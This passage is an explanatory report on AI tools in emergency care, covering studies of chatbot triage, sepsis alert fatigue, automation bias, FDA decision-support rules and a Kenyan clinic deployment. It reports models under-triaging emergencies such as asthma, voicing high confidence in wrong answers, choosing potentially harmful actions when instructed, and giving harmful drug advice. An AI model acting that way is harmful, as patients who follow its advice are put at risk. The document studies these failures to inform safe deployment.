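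In 33 of the 64 responses to emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. This is under-triage, rating a patient's condition as less urgent than it is. The tool also rated minor illnesses as more urgent than they were, although it sent none of those patients to an emergency department.

The four emergency cases described only two patients. One had diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic, and the tool under-triaged this patient in 5 of 32 responses. The other was a 36-year-old man with asthma who was still wheezing after using his inhaler four times, and the tool under-triaged him in 28 of 32. In one version of his case, ChatGPT Health described his carbon dioxide level as "mildly elevated, an early sign you're not ventilating well". People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast and have low carbon dioxide,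 so a raised level suggests they are tiring. The tool then pointed out that he could still speak in full sentences and advised him to see a doctor within a day or two. A clinician could have noticed the contradiction, but a frightened patient would probably have remembered the advice to wait.

The 52% figure is a poor estimate of how often the tool misses emergencies in general. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested it on stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the aorta, and none of its 128 responses under-triaged the case. Adding these to the original 64 gives 33 misses in 192, or 17%. The asthma result is more informative than either percentage because it shows that the tool can get nearly every answer wrong for one kind of emergency while handling textbook cases well.

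Irrelevant information also affected a safety feature. When a man wrote that he had thought about taking a lot of pills, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses. The banner appeared in none of the responses when the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same message.

OpenAI's spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to DHInsights, the company argues that people are supposed to have a conversation with the tool and answer its follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubted that the tool would do better with the incomplete accounts that real patients give. OpenAI's objection has some merit for the version of the asthma case that gave only symptoms, but it is weaker for the version with test results, in which the tool already had the carbon dioxide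 level and still under-triaged the case in 13 of 16 responses.

### How the answer format changes the advice

The Mount Sinai prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters and told it not to ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six other models on the 60 cases without the variations, using the original prompt and several alternatives. For the four emergency cases, the table shows the share of responses that the researchers scored as under-triage.

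| Input and answer format | Under-triage |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, one of four letters with an explanation | 17% |
| Original wording, answer in free text | 35% |
| Patient's own style, answer in free text | 50% |
| Patient's own style, one letter only | 21% |

With the original prompt, every error came from the asthma case without test results. The 50% figure overstates the severity of the errors in response to patient-style messages. Models typically told the patient with ketoacidosis to check their glucose and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. The graders, which were also language models, often scored this advice as "within 24–48 hours". A physician who reviewed a sample rated two such answers as safe, and did not agree that the asthma patient necessarily needed to go to an emergency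 department.

An earlier experiment by the same team had the opposite result. On the team's own asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in only 4 of 25 when it had to choose a letter. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in all 25 free-text answers and in none of the 25 letter answers. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that much of the original failure rate comes from the test rather than the models. But a system that dispatches an ambulance on a model's advice has to turn the answer into yes or no, either by making the model choose or by having another program interpret its prose. Because the answer format is part of such a system, a hospital should test exactly the format it plans to use. About 60% of the free-text answers depended on information the model did not have, such as a glucose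 reading. "Go now if your ketones are high" is sensible advice for someone with a working meter, but a person with worsening ketoacidosis may become too confused to use one.

Newer models still miss some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three of them on respiratory questions. Out of 50 high-risk responses per model, the number under-triaged was 4 for ChatGPT-5.5, 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reported better results for six models, which were 89% accurate overall and generally recognized emergencies well. However, half of those cases needed immediate care, so a program that always recommended it would have been 50% accurate.

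Asking a model how sure it is does not reliably expose its mistakes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) recorded 23 under-triaged emergencies, and the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 of those wrong answers. They also reported high confidence in 95.6% of all their answers, so the ratings gave almost no information about which answers were wrong.

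### Advice that changes with wording

Patients differ in how they describe the same symptoms. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote medical cases to swap or remove the patient's gender, or to make the tone more colourful or more uncertain. Five models and ten physicians then judged whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians on the original text.

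GPT-4o was right on 91.7% of the original cases, slightly more than the physicians' 90.5%. Its accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points when the cases were rewritten in colourful language. Some rewrites may have changed how urgent a case seemed, which would make a different answer reasonable, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority view had stayed the same. In these cases, averaged over all four kinds of rewrite, physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while the models' fell by between 1.3 points (MedGemma) and 14.2 (DeepSeek-R1-32B). GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points.

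These are older models, and the cases included cancer and skin problems as well as urgent complaints. Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, whereas ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma. Telling a model to be more cautious could therefore help some patients but crowd waiting rooms with others who don't need care.

A single label can lead a language model to give an emergency patient lower priority. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports on a study by Philip Jarrett and colleagues that used emergency records from Stanford and a Boston hospital. The researchers paired patients who looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later got worse, and asked models whom to see first. With neutral information, the models picked the patient who got worse at a rate well above chance. Describing that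 patient as a heavy user of the emergency department switched the choice to the other patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%.

Stigmatising phrases harmed the models' performance more than neutral versions of the same information, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect. The study used 221,556 comparisons and judged the models by what happened to real patients, which is stronger evidence than agreement with a panel of doctors. However, the models compared two patients at a time, while a triage nurse has to rank a whole waiting room. Nurses can also share the same prejudice. Hospitals could remove stigmatising phrases before the model reads the record, although a psychiatric history is sometimes relevant to an emergency.

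### Errors of omission

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) measured the potential harm of following a model's advice exactly. The benchmark has 100 cases from questions that Stanford primary care doctors sent to specialists, plus ten reworded versions of each. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions on a scale from 1 to 9. A system makes an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or lower. An error counts as potentially causing severe harm only if the action was rated 1 or 9 and all three raters agreed.

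The main score weights mild, moderate and severe errors at 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a patient needs one action whose omission could cause severe harm, one whose omission could cause moderate harm and three minor ones, for a total of 35 points. A plan with only the most important action gets 24 points (69%), more than a plan with the other four, which gets 11 (31%). The benchmark then combines this percentage with a similar one for how many of the recommended actions were appropriate.

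Twenty language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing had that potential in 37% of cases, so the worst system's rate was only about a third lower than that of no advice, and the best system's was about 92% lower. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are particularly hard to catch because a patient or nurse can question a drug that appears on the screen but may never think of a test missing from the advice.

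The rates do not apply to emergency care. The cases were mostly puzzling but not urgent, and many of the omissions concerned counselling or follow-up. The automated grader was also strict, and often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. The scoring method can still be used for emergency care, and would heavily penalise a plan for leaving out the one treatment needed immediately.

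In a randomised part of the study, 101 US physicians, 21 of them in emergency medicine, each wrote plans for six cases. They had conventional references for two cases, GPT-5.4 for two, and any resource they liked for the other two. Access to AI improved their plans, but physicians who used it still scored below many of the systems working alone. They often left out the model's good suggestions. Adding all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their plans would have raised their scores above the model's, so the physicians must also have contributed things it had missed. The scoring probably gives software some advantage, since it rewards complete written plans and a busy physician may not write down every routine step.

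A second model can do some of the checking. Wu and colleagues found that having one model review another's answer could reduce errors, especially when the models came from different companies and the final reviewer was a strong model. This review is quick, which makes it attractive in an emergency. But the second model receives the same text as the first, so neither would detect a catheter that nobody had recorded.

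### Unsafe instructions and safety reminders

A model can identify the right treatment and still follow a dangerous instruction. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a Mount Sinai-led experiment published in *Communications Medicine*. The researchers gave 20 freely downloadable models 601 cases, 100 of them derived from real hospital records, and had them choose between safe and potentially harmful actions. Some prompts included a short reminder to verify a request or refer it to someone else if it conflicted with safety.

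The reminders reduced harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% overall, a drop of about two-fifths, and 19 of the 20 models improved. Reminders take almost no effort to add, so developers have little reason to leave them out. But about one choice in ten was still potentially harmful, even in a test that listed a safe option.

The models were also inconsistent. The researchers ran each test ten times, and in 80.4% of these groups of ten, all the answers fell into the same category. In the rest, the answers sometimes switched between safe and harmful. A hospital that tries each case only once could therefore approve a model because of a safe answer that the model would not always repeat.

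### Microsoft's system and the limits of simulated cases

The strongest recent evidence in favour of AI concerns diagnosis. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 80% of typical emergency cases, compared with 47% for generalist physicians. On much harder cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians 36%.

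The gap is too large to dismiss, and it is consistent with the advantage MIRA, the agent described earlier, had over physicians on emergency records. But the physicians' accuracy was 78% in the MIRA study and 47% in Microsoft's, a bigger difference than the one between the two AI systems. Human scores seem to depend heavily on the cases and the simulation's design. 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that Microsoft did not test the specialists who would normally handle the hard cases. It adds that much of the system's improvement came from better underlying models, which suggests newer ones may do better. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes and that a hospital study is planned.

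A correct diagnosis is also only part of a treatment recommendation. ChatGPT Health recognised the asthma attack and got the urgency wrong.

Simulated cases let researchers include rare emergencies, change one word at a time and repeat a case without risk to anyone. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, used such controlled comparisons to study emergency triage. They found language models more robust than conventional machine learning when the data shifted or were incomplete, which is useful for a hospital whose patients differ from those in the training records.

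Simulations mostly leave out the difficulty of getting the facts from a patient. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public. Three models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when they received the full description, but in fewer than 34.5% when people described the problem in conversation. People with AI help did no better than those without it. The models in that study are now old, but newer ones also depend on what users tell them.

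For example, a woman might report a headache without mentioning that it reached full strength within seconds, a warning sign of bleeding around the brain that a good clinician would ask about. Sivanathan and colleagues also describe a test of 1,000 simulated headache consultations in which researchers cut the information to 20% of the full history. The share of cases that a model identified as not yet decidable rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

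### Why high accuracy can hide severe errors

Average accuracy counts a missed emergency and an unnecessary hospital visit as one error each. Suppose two models advise the same 1,000 people, 20 of whom need emergency care, as follows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed, out of 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Unnecessary emergency visits, out of 980 | 10 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 91.9% |

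Model A is more accurate but misses half of the emergencies. Model B catches nine of those but causes 70 more unnecessary visits, so it is safer if one missed emergency does more harm than about eight unnecessary visits. Most people would accept that many visits to avoid missing a heart attack, although an emergency department that is already full might not be able to handle them.

Excluding difficult cases can raise the average further. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a primary care system whose leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of encounters that passed a confidence filter, but only 87.0% of those that did not. They also cite a study in Kenyan clinics in which 99% of a model's guidance agreed with local guidelines, but 7.8% of encounters included harmful recommendations.

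Detecting rare errors also requires very large tests. If a model misses a share p of emergencies, its chance of getting n independent ones right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. Researchers would therefore need to test a model on about 300 emergencies without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 100, and on about 3,000 to show that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. The 128 correct answers on textbook emergencies in the ChatGPT Health test provide much less assurance than correct answers for 128 different patients would, because they came from variations on only four conditions, and repeating those cases thousands of times would not have revealed the problem with asthma.

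## Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is a decline in the attention people pay to warnings after seeing many that were false or needed no action. It can affect any system in which software warns and a person responds. Because a correct recommendation helps a patient only if someone acts on it, alert fatigue gives hospitals a reason to consider letting the software respond by itself.

### How false alerts accumulate

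Sepsis is uncommon even among hospital patients. At Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston, it occurred in 1,049 of 31,951 hospital stays and emergency visits (3.3%), according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Missing a case can be fatal, so hospitals set a low alert threshold. At the threshold tested there, version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model flagged 62% of stays with sepsis and 12.4% of stays without it, producing about 3,800 false alerts and 650 correct ones, a ratio of about six to one.

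Repeated scoring adds false alerts. In the four-system validation by Wong and colleagues, about 4% of individual scores at Michigan were false alarms, but 17% of patients without sepsis had at least one. The median patient there had 93 scores, one every 15 minutes. A patient's scores resemble each other, so false alarms recur in the same people. If the scores had been independent, nearly everyone would have set off an alert.

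When an alert is usually wrong, staff learn this, and some start to close it without reading it. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large health system where pop-ups that required a response appeared 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of staff time. That averages less than five seconds each, which is too short to reassess a patient. Because a correct alert looks the same as the false ones before it, staff are likely to spend just as little time on it.

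### Fatigue, workload and good judgement

Doctors may override an alert because they have stopped paying attention, are too busy to deal with it, or know it is wrong. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against equating overrides with fatigue, since an alert may duplicate an earlier one or concern an exception doctors already know about.

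Researchers often fail to distinguish alert fatigue from other reasons clinicians override alerts. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a measurable definition of alert fatigue, which was based on the number of alerts. They recommend looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, and suggest comparing override rates across types of alert. Fatigued clinicians would override every type at a similar rate, whereas clinicians who underestimate one kind of danger would mostly override alerts about that danger. Cutting the number of alerts should help fatigued clinicians, but it might remove warnings that clinicians who underestimate a danger need. Stating the danger more clearly would be better for them.

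Emergency doctors still seem to be somewhat selective about which alerts they override. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, published in 2020, reports that doctors in an academic emergency department overrode 64% of 102,887 drug alerts. The rate was 57% for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. Newer figures cover whole institutions rather than emergency departments. Al Wahsh and colleagues found that, in the first half of 2023, staff at their institution overrode the eleven most overridden pop-ups about 95% of the time and the rest 75% of the time.

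Experts can also judge whether each override was justified. Across the 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, the share of justified overrides ranged from 29% to 100%, so an override rate alone is a poor measure of safety. *Inappropriate overriding of EHR alerts linked to 6-fold increase in adverse events*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a study of 2,448 overrides in which reviewers judged 81.6% to be justified. Actual or potential drug harm followed 2.74 of every 100 justified overrides and 16.5 of every 100 unjustified ones. Unjustified overrides were less than a fifth of the total but accounted for more than half of this harm.

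Clinicians' own reports of fatigue can be misleading. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some doctors reported less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested several explanations for alert fatigue against the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. Clinicians with more visits per year were no less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. These results suggest that the number and repetition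 of alerts matter more than total workload or gradual habituation. But ignoring reminders may partly cause the repeats, because an ignored reminder is likely to come back. An annual count of visits also can't show whether clinicians accept fewer reminders during a very busy hour.

*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, a decision-support tool built on several language models. The study ran for four weeks in a busy emergency department and covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Doctors' use of it fell from 68% to 30% over the study period. Within a shift, each additional hour lowered the odds that a doctor would open the tool by 28% (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). At that rate, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 21%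 chance after four hours and a 7% chance after eight.

Poor advice is unlikely to explain why doctors consulted the tool less often late in a shift, since expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as appropriate. False alarms are also an unlikely cause, because doctors had to open the tool themselves. Yesil blames exhaustion, which is plausible, but doctors late in a shift may also see fewer new patients and spend more time handing over existing ones. The pattern is worrying for clinician review because doctors may consult even a good tool least when they are most tired.

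### Version 1 at Michigan and in Houston

The best-known evidence on sepsis alerts concerns software that Epic has since replaced. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested version 1 of Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan from 2018 and 2019. The model flagged 6,971 of them (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Karandeep Singh told Malcom that even if staff responded only to a patient's first alert, they would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case.

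Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied the same version in the emergency departments of two county hospitals in Houston. The alert appeared in 7,183 of 145,885 encounters in 2023. Sepsis began within six hours of the alert in 550 of these. The other 6,633 alerts were false by that standard, or 12 for each correct one. Sensitivity within six hours was 14.7%.

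That percentage leaves out 1,703 patients with sepsis whose alerts fell outside the six-hour window. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity to 10%. Elsewhere the paper reports 1,126 alerts in the six hours before sepsis, which would raise the sensitivity to 21%. The alert caught few cases in time by any of these counts.

The median warning time was zero minutes, with an 80% interval from 12 hours before the onset of sepsis to 6 hours 42 minutes after it. In half of the sepsis cases with an alert, the alert came after onset. Many of these late alerts probably interrupted doctors who were already treating the patient. Doctors learn from such interruptions to ignore the next alert, even though the diagnosis was right.

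The Epic Sepsis Model had an average AUROC of 0.65 in a meta-analysis of studies published up to August 2025, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic replied that most of the studies tested its first-generation models. Version 2 has done better in direct comparisons.

### Counting patients or predictions

The Tufts study shows that version 2 can appear to perform well or poorly in the same patients, depending on what researchers count. The hospitals used Epic's general version without local training and ran it without showing staff its scores.

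The usual method evaluates the model once per hospital stay, using the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who develop sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.86 by this method, and 14.5% of its alerts were correct. The second method evaluates the model every hour, using the highest score of the previous two hours and checking whether sepsis begins within the next eight. The average AUROC was then 0.62, and only 4% of alerts were correct, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

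Two invented patients show where the difference comes from. One develops sepsis 20 hours after arrival, and her score exceeds the threshold at every hourly check from hour 4 to hour 19. The other never develops sepsis but exceeds the threshold at 24 hourly checks. Counting by patient gives one correct alert and one false one. Counting by prediction gives 8 correct alerts and 32 false ones, because the first patient's alerts before hour 12 came more than eight hours before onset and also count as false.

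| Test | What counts as a correct alert | Alerts that were correct | False alerts per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan | Sepsis during the rest of the stay | 12% | 7 |
| Version 1, Houston | Sepsis within six hours | 7.6% | 12 |
| Version 1, Houston | Sepsis at any time in the stay, even before the alert | 31.4% | 2 |
| Version 2, Tufts, by stay | Sepsis within eight hours of the highest score | 14.5% | 6 |
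| Version 2, Tufts, by prediction | Sepsis within eight hours of that hour's check | 4% | 24 |

Counting by stay also favours the model because patients without sepsis leave sooner. Their median stay at Tufts was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm. The gap between the two methods may usually be smaller than it was at Tufts. The paper cites another validation that tested a copy of version 2 trained on the health system's own patients, and there the AUROC fell only from 0.89 to 0.84.

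The right way to count false alerts depends on what each alert requires staff to do. If a hospital adds each flagged patient to a watchlist once, the relevant figure is six false alerts per true one. If a pop-up returns every time somebody opens the chart, the figure is closer to 24, although the actual number of interruptions depends on how often staff open charts. A hospital that considers only the first figure may approve a system that its nurses find unbearable.

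### Silencing, ranking and removing alerts

Ancker's results make repeated alerts an obvious thing to cut, but when the Tufts researchers simulated silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. The researchers suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often trigger early false alarms, which then suppress later, more useful ones. For example, an alert one hour after arrival would block further warnings until hour 9, even if the patient was deteriorating by hour 6 and met the definition of sepsis at hour 10. The simulation may overstate the harm, since a nurse who took the first alert seriously might still be watching the patient. Most of the remaining alerts would still be false, as in the four-system validation. Ending the silence early if the score rises sharply might be safer, but the Tufts team did not test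 that.

A simpler approach is to remove or fix the alerts that staff override most often. At the institution Al Wahsh and colleagues studied, eleven of 1,500 kinds of pop-up accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Fixing those eleven could spare staff many interruptions, but someone would first need to check whether any of them occasionally prevents serious harm.

Tiered alerts reserve interruptions for the most urgent warnings and put the rest on a list or a display. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that tiering has proved feasible in single-site studies, as has software that learns which alerts each prescriber ignores. Such software is riskier than tiering because it could hide the alerts that a tired doctor wrongly dismisses. Tiering also carries a risk, because patients with early sepsis often have middling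 scores, and a system that interrupts only for high scores will tend to interrupt late.

### The MetroHealth trial

The best evidence for any remedy comes from a randomised trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland, which sent version 1's alerts to a pharmacist as well as to the emergency staff. *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, 2021) describes how the hospital prepared for it. The model first ran silently for nine months and would have raised fewer than 12 alerts a day in the emergency department. In 53.6% of cases it would have alerted before the first antibiotic dose, so the alerts could have led to earlier treatment. The hospital then standardised its response to sepsis for all patients and included pharmacists in it.

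*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 598 patients between August and December 2019. When the model flagged a patient in the intervention group, the record system notified a pharmacist and a marker appeared on the department's electronic track board. The marker was a plain flag with no score and required no extra clicks. In the control group, the system recorded the alert without showing it to anyone.

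| | Alert shown (285 patients) | Alert hidden (313 patients) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours | 0.039 |
| Median time from alert to antibiotic order | 0.6 hours | 1.4 hours | 0.043 |
| Median time from order to first dose | 0.4 hours | 0.7 hours | 0.001 |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 0.011 |
| Deaths within 28 days | 6.0% | 9.9% | 0.077 |

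About 70% of patients in each group received antibiotics, so the faster treatment did not come from treating more people. Diagnoses of the bowel infection *C. difficile* did not differ either. The difference in deaths could be due to chance.

The model was the same one that performed poorly at Michigan. Tarabichi attributes the different result partly to limiting the model to the emergency department and partly to measuring how it helped clinicians rather than how it performed alone. The shorter time from order to first dose also suggests that the pharmacists made a difference, since a flag alone would mainly speed up the order. But every patient in the intervention group had both the flag and the pharmacist, so the trial can't separate their effects. It ran for only five months at one hospital and did not report whether responses declined, so it shows that a well-directed alert can work,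 but not that staff will keep responding for years.

Evidence for routing alerts to a wider team is weaker. In *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), an alert prompted nurses at two children's emergency departments to call a sepsis huddle, a quick team meeting at the bedside. Mean time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a borderline result, and children received their first fluids 16.7 minutes sooner. The study compared periods before and after the change, so other improvements in care may have contributed.

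*From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency department studies in which sepsis alerts were associated with 19% lower mortality. However, Tarabichi noted in 2021 that most research on such systems used before-and-after designs, and that recorded sepsis mortality tends to fall over time anyway. Kshatri also argues that hospitals should measure alert burden and overtreatment as well as speed.

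### The temptation to let software act

If staff ignore alerts, a hospital can have the software order treatment itself. Automatic orders do not slow down over a long shift, and the software would still order treatment for a septic patient whose correct alert a staff member had closed in five seconds.

In the Michigan study of version 1, only 183 of the 6,971 flagged patients had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics. Automatic treatment would have meant treating 38 people for each one who stood to get antibiotics sooner.

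The MetroHealth results allow a rough estimate of what automatic orders could achieve in a better-run system. They could save at most the median 36 minutes between alert and order, because a nurse would still have to give the drug. If each hour of delay raises mortality by 4%, as in the research cited earlier, saving 36 minutes would prevent one or two deaths per 1,000 flagged patients at the trial's 6% death rate. About 300 of those 1,000 would receive antibiotics that clinicians had chosen not to give. A single dose of antibiotics rarely does serious harm, so automatic orders for antibiotics alone might do more good than harm. Automatic fluids are harder to defend, because some of those 300 will have failing hearts or kidneys. Tarabichi also warns that pressure to act faster can cause misdiagnosis and antibiotic overuse, as happened with an earlier target for treating pneumonia.

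Automation also makes false alerts more dangerous, because clinicians no longer have the chance to dismiss them before treatment starts. Dismissing a false alert protects the patient, even when a clinician does it out of habit. At the Tufts threshold, the model would have wrongly flagged about 50 stays a day across the three hospitals. An ordinary false alert takes staff a few seconds and reduces their trust, but one that places orders automatically could start an unnecessary treatment. If every new alert can trigger another dose or another litre of fluid, counting predictions measures the danger better than counting stays.

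A hospital might try to keep that protection by alerting staff to each automatic order and giving them ten minutes to cancel it. But most of these alerts would concern patients without sepsis. A doctor who has learned to ignore alerts will ignore these too, and the treatment will go ahead.

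## What clinicians catch when they review under time pressure

Clinician review can fail because nobody reads the recommendation or because somebody reads it and trusts it too much. The second failure, automation bias, leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is following incorrect advice. The nurse in Nevada would have made one if he had started fluids just because the alert and the protocol called for them. An error of omission is failing to act because the software gave no prompt, as when a nurse sees a feverish, confused patient but moves on because the screen shows no sepsis flag.

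Without clinician review, every wrong recommendation takes effect, including those a clinician would have stopped. Patients also receive good recommendations that a clinician would have rejected or delayed. Hospitals tend to assume that removing review does more harm than good, but the evidence for this is weaker than one might expect.

### The FDA's rule for time-critical software

The US exemption for some decision-support software dates from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Staff of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained it at a town hall in March 2026. The transcript, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), gives four criteria that exempt software must meet:

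1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

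In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA says that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the fourth criterion, because a clinician is "unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis of the recommendations". It adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations, when people cannot adequately consider other information.

An alert that detects sepsis or stroke is a regulated device, and so is software that recommends the antidote to digoxin, a heart drug, based on a patient's symptoms and blood level of the drug. The FDA can treat the same function differently depending on how soon somebody has to act. When only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that picks a care pathway for chronic low back pain, but it does intend to regulate software that picks one for acute back pain after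 an injury.

Software is not a medical device just because it is used in acute care. FDA staff said the test is whether the clinician has time to consider the basis of the recommendation, and that even some software that predicts harm within 24 hours might not count as a device. A language model can also fall outside the device category if it lets the clinician check the basis of its advice.

The 2022 guidance addressed urgency under the third criterion, which excluded software intended to support time-critical decisions. The 2026 guidance removed that line, but several of its examples still treat such software as a device. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* notes that many readers misread the removal to mean that time-critical software could now be exempt. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes much of the new guidance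 as a reframing of the FDA's earlier statements.

Lawyers object mainly to the vagueness of the FDA's revised guidance. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical, a question open since 2022. For example, a company whose software suggests antibiotics for pneumonia may not know whether a decision that can wait four hours is time-critical. National Law Review adds that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge whether only one option is clinically appropriate. Critics of the 2022 guidance had filed a formal petition against it. According to National Law Review, the FDA rejected the petition in January 2025 and a year later relaxed some of the positions it had defended.

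The rule does not require clinician review. The wearable defibrillator is a regulated device that gives shocks nobody reviews. Where clinicians cannot check each recommendation, the rule keeps the product under FDA oversight. FDA oversight is a reasonable way to find out whether software works on average, but it cannot reveal that a particular patient has a dialysis catheter.

### How hurried clinicians respond to advice

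The FDA cites a 2004 aerospace conference paper by M. L. Cummings to support its claim that urgency increases automation bias. The claim is plausible, but evidence on alert fatigue shows that clinicians under pressure also make the opposite mistake and ignore advice. Which mistake they make probably depends on what happens when they do nothing. An overloaded doctor accepts an order by default if it goes ahead unless somebody cancels it, and rejects it by default if it needs a signature.

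In the 2023 study *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 24 intensive care clinicians worked through real sepsis cases with treatment advice from a system modelled on the AI Clinician. They sometimes ignored the advice or trusted it, but they also often followed one part and rejected or postponed another. Explanations generally made them more confident in the software, which is useful only when its advice is correct.

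Accepting only part of a recommendation can be dangerous when its treatments depend on each other. A doctor who accepts the AI Clinician's smaller volume of fluid but postpones the vasopressor recommended with it is following a plan that neither the doctor would have chosen nor the software would have recommended, and it may leave the patient's low blood pressure untreated.

### Harmful and helpful advice in sixteen Kenyan clinics

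The most detailed count of what clinicians catch in real care comes from *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 16 urgent and primary care clinics that the company Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of the staff are clinical officers, who are not physicians but can diagnose and prescribe independently. After writing up a patient, they could press a button to send the notes to the language model GPT-4o, which returned several paragraphs of advice that they were free to ignore.

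Trained physicians reviewed 1,469 of these encounters from July to September 2024. They judged the model's advice potentially harmful in 115 (7.8%), rating 37 as major safety concerns and 78 as minor. The most common problem was an inappropriate drug.

| What the clinician did with the harmful advice | Encounters | Share of the 115 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted it fully | 25 | 22% |
| Adopted it partly | 42 | 37% |
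| Did not act on it | 48 | 42% |

Clinicians adopted at least part of the harmful advice in 67 encounters, or 4.6% of the total. Follow-up found no patients who were harmed as a result.

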